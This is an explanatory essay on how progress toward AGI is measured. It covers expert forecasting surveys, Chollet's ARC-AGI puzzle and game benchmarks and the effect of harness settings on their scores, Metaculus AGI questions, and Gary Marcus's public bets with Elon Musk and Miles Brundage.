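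If the forecasts had been well calibrated, about half of the tasks would have been done by their 50 per cent dates. One in five is a poor score, but five tasks are too few to prove much, and these ten are not a random sample. The forecasts look better on the complete list, which includes nine tasks with forecast dates from 2023 to 2026 that involve answering questions, writing an essay, translating, transcribing speech, reading aloud or providing telephone banking. Language and speech models can now do most of these at roughly the required level, though few people have tested them against the exact wording. The respondents were probably about right on several of these and somewhat too late on the essay, which they put at 2026.

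Grace wanted tasks close to narrow existing projects, which may explain the pattern. Researchers in 2016 knew that people were already working on Angry Birds, StarCraft and robots that handle cloth, so these tasks seemed near. Writing a bestseller or winning the Putnam competition seemed decades away because no comparable project was close to doing either. Then a single kind of model, trained on text, became good at writing, programming and mathematics without a separate project for each. Meanwhile, some of the projects that had looked close to success ran into practical difficulties, or the laboratories that could have finished them lost interest.

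Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, forecasts for 21 of the original 32 tasks moved earlier and those for 11 moved later. On average, they moved one year earlier. Most of the individual changes could be due to chance. Among respondents who gave dates for fixed probabilities, only seven tasks showed a statistically significant change, all toward earlier dates. These included the bestseller, the 5 km race and speech transcription. Forecasts for StarCraft and LEGO moved slightly later, but by too little to be meaningful.

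Grace and colleagues kept every original task in the later survey, whether or not they thought machines had already done it. This lets them compare answers across years, but it means that a forecast can refer to something that has already happened. A respondent who says that good Python code is two years away may be reading the wording more strictly, or may not have noticed that machines can already write it.

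### Every task or every occupation

In the 2024 survey, researchers gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2042 and the automation of all occupations an even chance by 2098. This 56-year gap is very odd. A job is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it seems they can do every job. The chance that all occupations are automatable by a given year should then be at least as high as the chance of HLMI by that year. The respondents' answers suggest the opposite, and the gap was even wider in each of the three earlier surveys.

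AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the two questions went to different participants, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about occupations. The survey software assigned people to the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views on average, and the difference in their answers must come mainly from the questions.

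Grace and colleagues say that they do not know the cause, and offer several possibilities:

- Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some of those asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disasters.
- "Occupation" may bring physical work to mind more readily than "task" does.
- Respondents may have thought about when employers would actually replace their workers, although both questions told them to consider only what was feasible.
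- The question about occupations comes at the end of a series. Respondents first say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that they think will be among the last to go.

Thinking through particular jobs may remind people of difficulties they overlook when they consider "every task" in the abstract. If so, putting any list of tests before a general question would lead people to predict later dates. The 2016 answers about AI research fit this explanation. One group of respondents thought it would take 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied, before a machine could replace an AI researcher. The other group expected machines to do every task, presumably including AI research, within 45 years.

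AI Impacts could test this by asking some people about all occupations without the series of examples. The existing results cannot separate the effect of the examples from the effects of the other differences. Examples can have large effects in other surveys. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to human survival. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events.

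The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the gap as a sign that respondents had not thought very hard. In *AI Impacts Survey*, he asked whether they really expected people to build machines that do everything better than humans and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". The objection is fair to anyone who holds both forecasts, but less fair to the respondents, since each of them saw only one of the questions.

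A smaller but equally puzzling gap separates the two ways of asking for probabilities. In 2023, people who gave a date for each probability put HLMI 17 years away, and people who gave a probability for each date put it 34 years away. The questions are logically equivalent and nobody knows which produces better forecasts, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight. The widely reported date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between the two groups' answers.

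AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes combining the questions about tasks and occupations, which gives a 20 per cent chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. Giving both dates is less misleading than giving either alone, because readers can see how uncertain the answer is. The combined forecast is also much less dramatic than the even chance by 2047 that comes from the HLMI question alone.

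### Who answered and who did not

The response rate has fallen from 21 per cent to 10. A low rate leaves more room for respondents to differ from non-respondents, though it does not by itself make a survey wrong. One reader, commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Grace's post presenting the third survey, argued that researchers who were not worried about AI would be less likely to open the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, mentions a different bias, that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

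In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace gave good answers to critics who suspected that worried researchers had driven the results of the 2023 survey. The invitations mentioned only the future of AI progress, so most people could not tell that the survey included questions about danger. The team offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work and sent several reminders. About 95 per cent of those who began the survey finished it, so there is little sign that people left in protest. A similar survey by O'Donovan and others had a response rate of only 4 per cent.

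Some doubt about the forecast dates remains. When the team looked up random samples of people who had and had not replied in 2023, it found that women were 66 per cent as likely to respond as the average, people with at least 1,000 citations 69 per cent, and people in Asia 84 per cent. The lower response rate in Asia probably made the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) slightly later, because respondents who had studied in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the others did.

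Researchers in industry were only 61 per cent as likely to respond as the average. Portfolio reports, citing the survey's authors, that by the fourth survey the companies building the most advanced models were publishing less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts takes its names, so their staff were probably under-represented among the people invited. Those staff are the most likely to have used the next generation of models before anyone else. They may also have financial reasons to expect fast progress, so including more of them would make the forecasts better informed but not necessarily more accurate.

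## ARC-AGI, a puzzle test that returned to games

AI Impacts published its list in 2016, so a laboratory could have spent years preparing for any task on it. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought success on such a task was poor evidence of intelligence because the developers know the task in advance. In November 2019 he released the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test made of small puzzles meant to be new to both the programs being tested and their developers. It has had two successors under the name ARC-AGI, and the newer one is a collection of video games.

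### Two ways to buy a skill

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers can "buy" skill at a task without making a program more intelligent, either by building in human knowledge, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or by supplying more training data. OpenAI's Dota 2 program trained on 45,000 years' worth of play, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably defeated it. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

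Chollet's extreme example is a program that stores situations in a table with a good response to each. In a new situation, it uses the response stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, the program could master any video game, but it would be no better at learning anything else.

People learn to play chess well by using abilities that would also help with other things, so chess skill is evidence of intelligence in a person but not in a program.

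### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills over some range of tasks. Measuring it requires accounting for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the test differs from the practice. If two programs with the same built-in knowledge learn to play an unfamiliar card game equally well, one after 50 games and the other after 50,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition. A program that could play well from the start would get almost no credit, since it had nothing to learn.

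Legg and Hutter's definition covers all possible problems, but Chollet thinks human intelligence is broad but not universal. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points, for example, but surprisingly bad at finding the longest. He therefore proposed comparing machines with people on tasks that require only what psychologists call core knowledge, the assumptions that humans may be born with. These include the ideas that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, and that small numbers can be compared. His test excludes language and general knowledge, which account for many of the points in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

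*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition of intelligence, welcomes the definition but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning. Chollet did not claim that it does; he said other definitions could be valid and that he wanted one researchers could use as a target.

### A puzzle from examples to answer

Each task in the first ARC has about three examples, each a pair of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzle below is invented, but its rule comes from a real task. R is a red square, B a blue square and a dot an empty square.

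```
             Input           Output

Example 1    R . . . B       . . . R B

Example 2    . B .           . B .
             . . .           . R .
             . . .           . . .
             . R .           . . .

Test         B . . . R R     ?
```

Several rules fit the first example. The red square might always move three places, or always move right, or move towards the blue square until they touch. In the second example it moves up two places, so neither the distance nor the direction is fixed, and only the third rule still fits.

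In the test, two red squares sit side by side. A person naturally sees them as one object and moves them left together until they reach the blue square, so the answer is `B R R . . .`.

The solver has three attempts to get the size of the grid and every square right. Almost every task has its own rule, so memorising one rule would not help with the next task. Each task also includes only a few examples, far too few for a program that learns from statistical patterns.

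### From the first version to the third

| Version | Design | Human result | Best early score | Recent high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (November 2019) | Grid puzzles with a few examples each | At least one of three high-IQ testers solved each task | About 20% (2020 competition) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same format, with several steps or rules to combine | More than 400 untrained people helped to confirm that every task was solvable | 24% (2025 competition) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
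| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Games without instructions | At least two of ten testers finished each game | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, at launch) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The first version lasted about five years. The winning program in the 2020 competition, which drew 913 teams, searched through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best competition entry, a program that trained further while taking the test, had reached 53.5 per cent. Ordinary language models did badly no matter how large they became. Scores then rose with OpenAI's o1 and o3, models that work through a problem before answering. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop to run the competitions, made the second version harder by requiring longer chains of reasoning. A typical task in the second version takes a person about five minutes, compared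 with 30 seconds in the first.

Reasoning models soon did well on that too. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) suspects that some of them had trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and learn from its successful attempts, millions of times over. As evidence, the foundation cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC-AGI files represent colours by numbers, and the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor which number stood for which colour. The model therefore knew the format, but the test doesn't show how much of its score came from such practice. If the foundation is right, developers had used data to gain skill at ARC, as Chollet said they could for any task they knew about.

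### Games without instructions

Chollet had considered interactive tests in 2019. He regretted that his puzzles gave a solver little chance to try out ideas and learn from the results. He also suggested training a program on one game and then testing how quickly it learned related games that its developers had never seen.

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The first level is an easy, wordless tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games are turn-based, so fast reactions don't help. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the new format was meant to require new abilities, including exploration, planning, memory and finding a goal.

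These games test something different from chess or Go. The rules of Go are public and fixed, so AlphaGo's developers could prepare and the program could play millions of practice games, whereas 110 of the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 are private. The designers also treated two games as too alike if one program could solve both while being less than half the length of two separate solutions. Above all, ARC-AGI-3 counts every move a player makes while still working out the rules, whereas a Go program's practice does not count against it. The test is closer to the unfamiliar video games in the 2012 roadmap, or to Togelius's proposed competition, than to a championship match.

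The score for each level is the human number of moves divided by the program's, squared. If the human figure is 10 moves and the program takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25 per cent. If it takes 100, it scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more.

The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The machines' scores are on a different scale. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games, while the best model at launch scored 0.50 per cent on the private ones. The gap was still huge, but narrower than the usual comparison of 100 per cent with less than 1 per cent suggests.

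Some of the difficulty may have come from the visual format. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored only 0.40 per cent on the official test, cleared every level. The comparison is not exact, because some of the puzzles are spatial and the public games are easier than the private ones.

### How the harness changed the scores

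A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools it can use during a test and what it remembers between moves. At first the foundation refused to use special harnesses for official scores, because some of the intelligence might come from the harness's designers rather than the model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game with a harness built at Duke University, and zero without it. On another game it scored zero both ways.

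But a plain harness can also understate what a model can do. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record with 7.8 per cent, and then Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of the company's model after every move, so the model could see only its past moves and brief notes. When this history grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

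Chollet accepted much of this argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he still considered harnesses designed for the benchmark unacceptable, but thought general settings available to every customer were fair if testers reported the settings and the cost. The headline's comparison was unfair because OpenAI's 38.3 per cent came from the easier public games and Opus 5's 30.2 per cent came from private ones.

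When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets any company's model carry forward notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
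|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better on the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than on the Standard harness with reasoning at maximum. The information the model could carry from one move to the next mattered more than how much it reasoned at each move.

The Standard score is better for comparing companies' models, because every model plays under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score is better evidence of what Astra can do when customers use it with OpenAI's own features. It is also reasonable to compare that score with people's, since people remember what they were thinking a move earlier. A game that takes a person a few minutes is not much of a test of long-term memory, though Hendrycks and colleagues might object that summarising old material disguises a weakness in it.

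### What OpenAI claimed and how the press told it

OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9 per cent, and quoted Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize foundation, who called Astra "the best model we've ever tested". On the Provider Adapter, at the maximum setting, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. This surprised the foundation, which had expected machines to keep needing more moves than people even after they could finish the games. The foundation nevertheless wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world.

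The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two models had used different harnesses. The Next Web admitted making the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large improvement. The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6 per cent, the score at the maximum setting, so the company seems to have switched to its best result.

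Other reporters were more careful. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, put the lower figure first. EconoTimes (2026) gave both figures and left open whether Astra met OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is about economic work.

Companies that make harnesses soon reported similar scores with older models. By its own account, Strands Agents scored 99.95 per cent with Claude Opus 5, more than three times the model's official score. High scores on the public games prove little, because the foundation released a program that gets 100 per cent on them by replaying human moves.

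### What the score leaves out

ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves a model makes during a game, but not its earlier practice. A model that has trained on thousands of similar games may need few moves because it has little left to learn. That practice should count against the model under Chollet's own definition of intelligence.

High scores on ARC-AGI-3 may partly reflect training on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a game with common mechanics but scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test cannot show what Anthropic did. OpenAI also released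 Astra months after the format became public, so the same doubt applies to its score.

The score also ignores computing costs. Astra's score of 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 over 55 games, or about $340 a game, while a human tester earned less than $18 for each game completed. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that AI systems with similar accuracy on ARC tests could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

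It is also unclear what a high score predicts. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had shown whether systems that do well at ARC also do well at anything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the related worry that the benchmarks measure only aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Astra's other results give this some support. The Next Web reports that Astra scored 61 on a broad index run by the firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced, although its ARC-AGI-3 score on the Standard harness was eight times as high. One index is not enough to settle the question, and the firm replaced that version of the index with a harder one the next day.

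### Whether a new version moves the goalposts

Some followers of the series complain that a test is impossible to pass if its makers replace it whenever a machine does well. Chollet answered a similar complaint in 2019, when he discussed the AI effect. He argued that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless the task is itself to learn many new skills. In his view, a chess program is the product of its developers' intelligence, so critics were not unfair when they refused to call it intelligent.

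This is a good defence of people who changed their minds about chess, but not of ARC, which Chollet designed to be the exception. He wrote then that a program with human-level results on ARC would be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He also warned that, like similar hopes for chess, this might prove completely wrong, especially if the test had shortcuts.

The foundation now offers a different defence. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and each version of ARC-AGI is meant to measure the remaining gap, which it calls "definitionally a moving target". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, before Astra succeeded, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also accepts that reasoning models' earlier successes reflect some ability to solve unfamiliar problems, though it suspects that their training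 included practice for the tests.

This defence is convincing for the first three versions, because each consists of tasks that people can do without special training. It also implies that the series should end when nobody can devise another such task that machines fail. The foundation may continue past that point. For its next benchmarks, it is considering open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Most people can't build an AI system, so a machine could fail such a test and still match an ordinary person at everything else. Denying that the machine is AGI because of that failure would raise the standard above what most people can do.

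## Lists turned into wagers and forecasting questions

People who bet on AI, or forecast it on a public website, have to agree beforehand on resolution criteria, the written rules for settling the bet or question. They can't write a harder test once machines do well on the first, as the makers of ARC-AGI did. Since 2020, forecasters and bettors have put several of the tests described so far into such rules, including the Turing test, Winograd schemas and an extension of Wozniak's cup of coffee. The result then depends on both the tests themselves and how many of them a machine has to pass.

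### Metaculus's easier question

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast future events and earn points for accuracy. It combines their forecasts into a community prediction. For a question about when an event will happen, it gives the median, the date by which the community gives the event an even chance of having happened.

The older of its two main questions about AGI, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, opened in January 2020. Its author wanted a definition based on established benchmarks and accepted that this probably set a somewhat lower bar than another question on the site. A single software system had to do four things, all supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

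- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90 per cent on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande, on which people also score at least 90 per cent
- reach the 75th percentile of that year's students on the full mathematics section of an SAT from about 2015 to 2020, working only from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data
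- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The Loebner Prize was a yearly chatbot contest, last held in 2019. Nobody won its silver medal, which was for a program that could pass as a person in typed conversation.

The four skills also had to belong to one "unified" system, to exclude a bundle of specialised programs. The system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report its progress while playing the game.

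Metaculus later changed "Artificial General Intelligence" in the title to "weakly general AI" and dropped the remark about the lower bar. The later version, reproduced in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), keeps the four tasks word for word. The new title fits them better because a system could pass all four and still be unable to hold a job or remember yesterday's conversation.

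Most of the tasks now look easy when taken one at a time. Language models have already passed the required scores on Winograd schemas and SAT mathematics, although outsiders cannot check how many SAT papers were in their training data. A strict judge might want longer conversations than the five-minute Turing tests that GPT-4.5 passed. Montezuma's Revenge is an exception, because no developer is known to have announced that a general model explored all 24 rooms within the time limit. In Manifold's play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on "no" because of that game and the rule about a unified system.

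### The harder question

In August 2020 Metaculus opened a second question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a market that copies its criteria, gives the four tasks in full. They only have to be possible for "at least some humans". The system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio, and the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine
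- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people and with suitable robot hardware
- answer at least 75 per cent of the questions correctly in every subject of a large question set by Dan Hendrycks and others, and 90 per cent on average
- solve at least 90 per cent of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, also by Hendrycks and others, with its first answer to each.

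The same rule about a unified system applies. The first forecasters cannot have read these criteria, which mention APPS, a benchmark that did not appear until 2021, and describe the model car as "circa-2021". The earliest forecasts may therefore refer to a somewhat different test.

Some people doubt that even this question is hard enough. Traders in a very small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, saw a 76 per cent chance that the first system to meet the criteria would not be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. The creator worried that a model could do everything on the list but be unable to develop new abilities.

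### How the dates moved

The table gives the community's even-chance date for each question. The 2020 figures are approximate. The figure for the easier question comes from Lifeboat's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), which places the predicted date of January 2026 about 25 years earlier than the date predicted in early 2020. The figure for the harder question comes from a weak source, TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026).

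| Date of the forecast | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2051 | About 2070 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| Early 2026 | – | 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The last row comes from Metaculus's list of AGI questions on 26 July 2026. The forecast dates for both questions moved decades earlier after 2020, but the easier question's date has since drifted later. In July 2023 the community expected weakly general AI in two and a half years. By July 2026 that date had passed, and the community expected its arrival in about two years. Over a similar period, the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys moved their forecasts earlier.

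The single dates also leave out how uncertain the forecasts are. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) showed a one-in-four chance that the event would happen by January 2026 and the same chance that it would happen after June 2030. By June 2026, those two dates had moved to November 2026 and March 2032.

### Why the slowest item sets the date

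Both questions require every item on the list. Suppose a system has a 95 per cent chance of passing one item by a certain date, a 90 per cent chance for each of two others, and a 50 per cent chance for the last. If the chances are independent, the probability that it passes all four is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.50 ≈ 0.38, or 38 per cent.

The four items are probably not independent, since one improvement to a model might help with several of them. Whatever the relation between them, the probability of passing all four is at most 50 per cent, the probability of passing the hardest one. It is also at least 25 per cent. The chances of failing the separate items are 5, 10, 10 and 50 per cent, so the chance of failing at least one is at most their sum, 75 per cent, which it reaches only if no two failures ever coincide.

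Progress on the easy items makes little difference to the probability of completing the whole list. If the items are independent, making the first one certain would raise that probability from 38 to just over 40 per cent, while raising the last one from 50 to 90 per cent would raise it to 69 per cent. Because the list requires every item, it cannot reach an even chance of completion before its slowest item does.

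A later date on Metaculus's easier question may mean only that forecasters have noticed that nobody is trying to finish Montezuma's Revenge under the stated conditions, not that they have become less impressed with AI. On the harder list, the model car will probably take the longest because it depends on robots. A language model could improve enormously without bringing that date any closer.

### Marcus's offer to Elon Musk

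At the end of May 2022 Elon Musk said on Twitter that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet him $100,000 that he was wrong. Marcus took AGI to mean intelligence that is "flexible and general", and about as resourceful and reliable as a person's. To make this testable, he adapted some tasks that he and Ernest Davis, the author of most of the original Winograd schemas, had just written at the request of someone working with Metaculus. He predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to:

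1. watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what motivates them
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters that go beyond the literal text
3. work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
4. reliably write bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language specification or by talking to a non-expert, without gluing together existing libraries
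5. convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

The film task repeats Marcus's comprehension challenge, and the cooking task extends the coffee test. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of the five tasks. Marcus reasoned that nobody could call a system general if it managed only one or two.

Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* that others had added to the stake, beginning with the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa. Ben Goertzel, who proposed the robot college student test, thought success on the tasks would be real progress. Kevin Kelly of the Long Now Foundation offered to host the bet, but Musk did not reply.

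In April 2024 Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025. Marcus renewed the challenge at much higher stakes in an open letter, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and again got no answer. On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) replied that Musk had just pushed his old date back by two years.

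Other forecasters thought Marcus would have lost the 2022 bet. In an early forecast, published alongside Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, the site's users gave a 96 per cent chance that AI would do at least three of the five tasks before 2030. They gave the novel task a 99 per cent chance and the proofs task 90 per cent. The threshold is easy in one respect, since a program without a body could meet it by skipping the kitchen task.

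### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus did find an opponent in December 2024. Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, had left OpenAI two months earlier and expected very rapid progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks in their bet. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. They took the tasks from Marcus's earlier lists but left out anything physical, such as cooking, partly because progress in hardware is hard to predict.

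If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Let *p* be the probability that Brundage wins. He breaks even when

*p* × $2,000 = (1 − *p*) × $20,000,

which gives *p* = 20/22, or about 91 per cent. By taking these odds he implied that he was at least that confident. Marcus warned readers not to infer his own confidence from them. The stakes are also softer than they look, because both men promised to donate their full amounts whatever happens. The winner only gains the right to choose where the other's money goes.

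In the early Metaculus forecast, 54 people gave Brundage a 17 per cent chance of winning. This is consistent with their confidence about the 2022 list, since the new bet has an earlier deadline, a higher threshold and harder tasks. Marcus and Brundage considered the first four tasks in the table achievable by ordinary adults and the next two to be at the level of human experts. The last four are meant to challenge the most proficient people alive.

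| Task | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Watch a new mainstream film without reading reviews, follow its twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters' conflicts and motives | Untested as worded |
| Read new mainstream novels without reading reviews, and reliably answer questions about plot and character that go beyond the literal text | Perhaps met |
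| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of the length and quality of New York Times obituaries, without obvious fabrications | Untested as worded |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in its world | Close |
| Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | Untested as worded |
| Reliably write bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language specification or by talking to a non-expert, without gluing together existing libraries | Not shown |
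| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | Not met |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human involvement | Not met |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement | Disputed |
| Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form suitable for checking | Probably close |

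"Untested as worded" means that no public trial is known to match the task.

At the end of 2025, Taylor judged in *2025 in AI predictions* that AI could perhaps do the reading task, but not as many as four of the ten tasks. Marcus had forecast that no single system would solve more than four by then, so his forecast for that year was right. The film task demands more than the reading task because the system also has to recognise what is funny and decide what to hold back from a summary.

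Fabrication is the main obstacle to the obituary and legal brief tasks. In September 2026 Marcus still named making things up as something machines do and people can usually avoid. The rule for briefs is stricter, because a single invented case fails the task, while an obituary only has to avoid obvious inventions.

The programming task is almost as strict. Zvi reports in *AI #190* that the amount of code written at Anthropic is rising exponentially, and that a small team there built a replacement for the code-hosting service GitHub in five months. This is good evidence of productivity, but the team were professionals, and nobody claims that the replacement has no bugs. Human experts rarely write 10,000 faultless lines either, so if the judges read "bug-free" literally, the task is much harder than the expert level Marcus and Brundage assigned to it.

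Video games are more promising for Brundage. GPT-6 Astra did extremely well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, at least with OpenAI's own memory features. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes more results on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). In June Anthropic's model Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play, but Pokémon is an old game, so the model may have read a lot about it. A system built specially for the card game Slay the Spire won six of ten attempts at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 two levels higher. The bet requires only the basics of a new game, which helps Brundage, but it requires them for almost any game.

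The two writing prizes look furthest away. Cotra calls AI agents' writing poor, and Zvi wrote in October that it still needs work.

Progress in mathematics has been much faster. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that OpenAI claimed in September to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Experts have not validated the solution, and doing so could take several years. Hundreds of results on other open problems followed in October. Few people had expected anything like this. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 had expected such a result in about 2054.

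These results also bear on the proof task. Cotra counts more than a dozen open questions for which AI agents produced proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers accepted, though writing such a proof is not quite the same as translating an existing one. Marcus and Brundage also made the task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The proofs may now rely only on theorems and definitions already in formal libraries, or ones the system can reach by reading a limited number of extra pages. The system has to convert all 20 papers.

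### What an eight-of-ten rule allows

Brundage can still win if two of the ten tasks fail, so the bet depends on the third-slowest. If the tasks were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would need a probability of about 89 per cent for him to reach his break-even point of 91 per cent. If he needed all ten, the same probabilities would give him only a 31 per cent chance of winning.

The tasks are not equally likely, however. Suppose the two writing prizes have a 10 per cent chance each, the scientific discovery has 60 per cent, and the other seven tasks have 95 per cent each. If the tasks are independent, Brundage's chance of winning is about 50 per cent, far below what his odds require, even though seven of the ten tasks are nearly certain.

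The books and the screenplays will probably succeed or fail together, because both depend on literary quality. If both fail, Brundage needs all of the other eight, including the scientific discovery. So the bet may depend on whether a great mathematical result counts as a "Nobel-caliber" scientific discovery, since mathematics has no Nobel Prize. It may also depend on whether a proof is paradigm-shifting and how much the company's staff contributed.

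A reader commenting on the bet objected that three of the tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI, since hardly anyone can win a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. Brundage would lose the bet even if a machine could do everything as well as an ordinary adult, so a win for Marcus would be weak evidence that AGI had not arrived.

A win for Brundage would be stronger evidence, because both men agreed in advance that eight successes would strongly support a claim to generality. But it might not end the argument. In February 2026 Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on particular tasks, however impressive, is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. This is consistent with the terms of the bet, since strong evidence can still be insufficient, and it means Marcus could lose the bet without changing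 his opinion.

### An offer that lost on its fastest items
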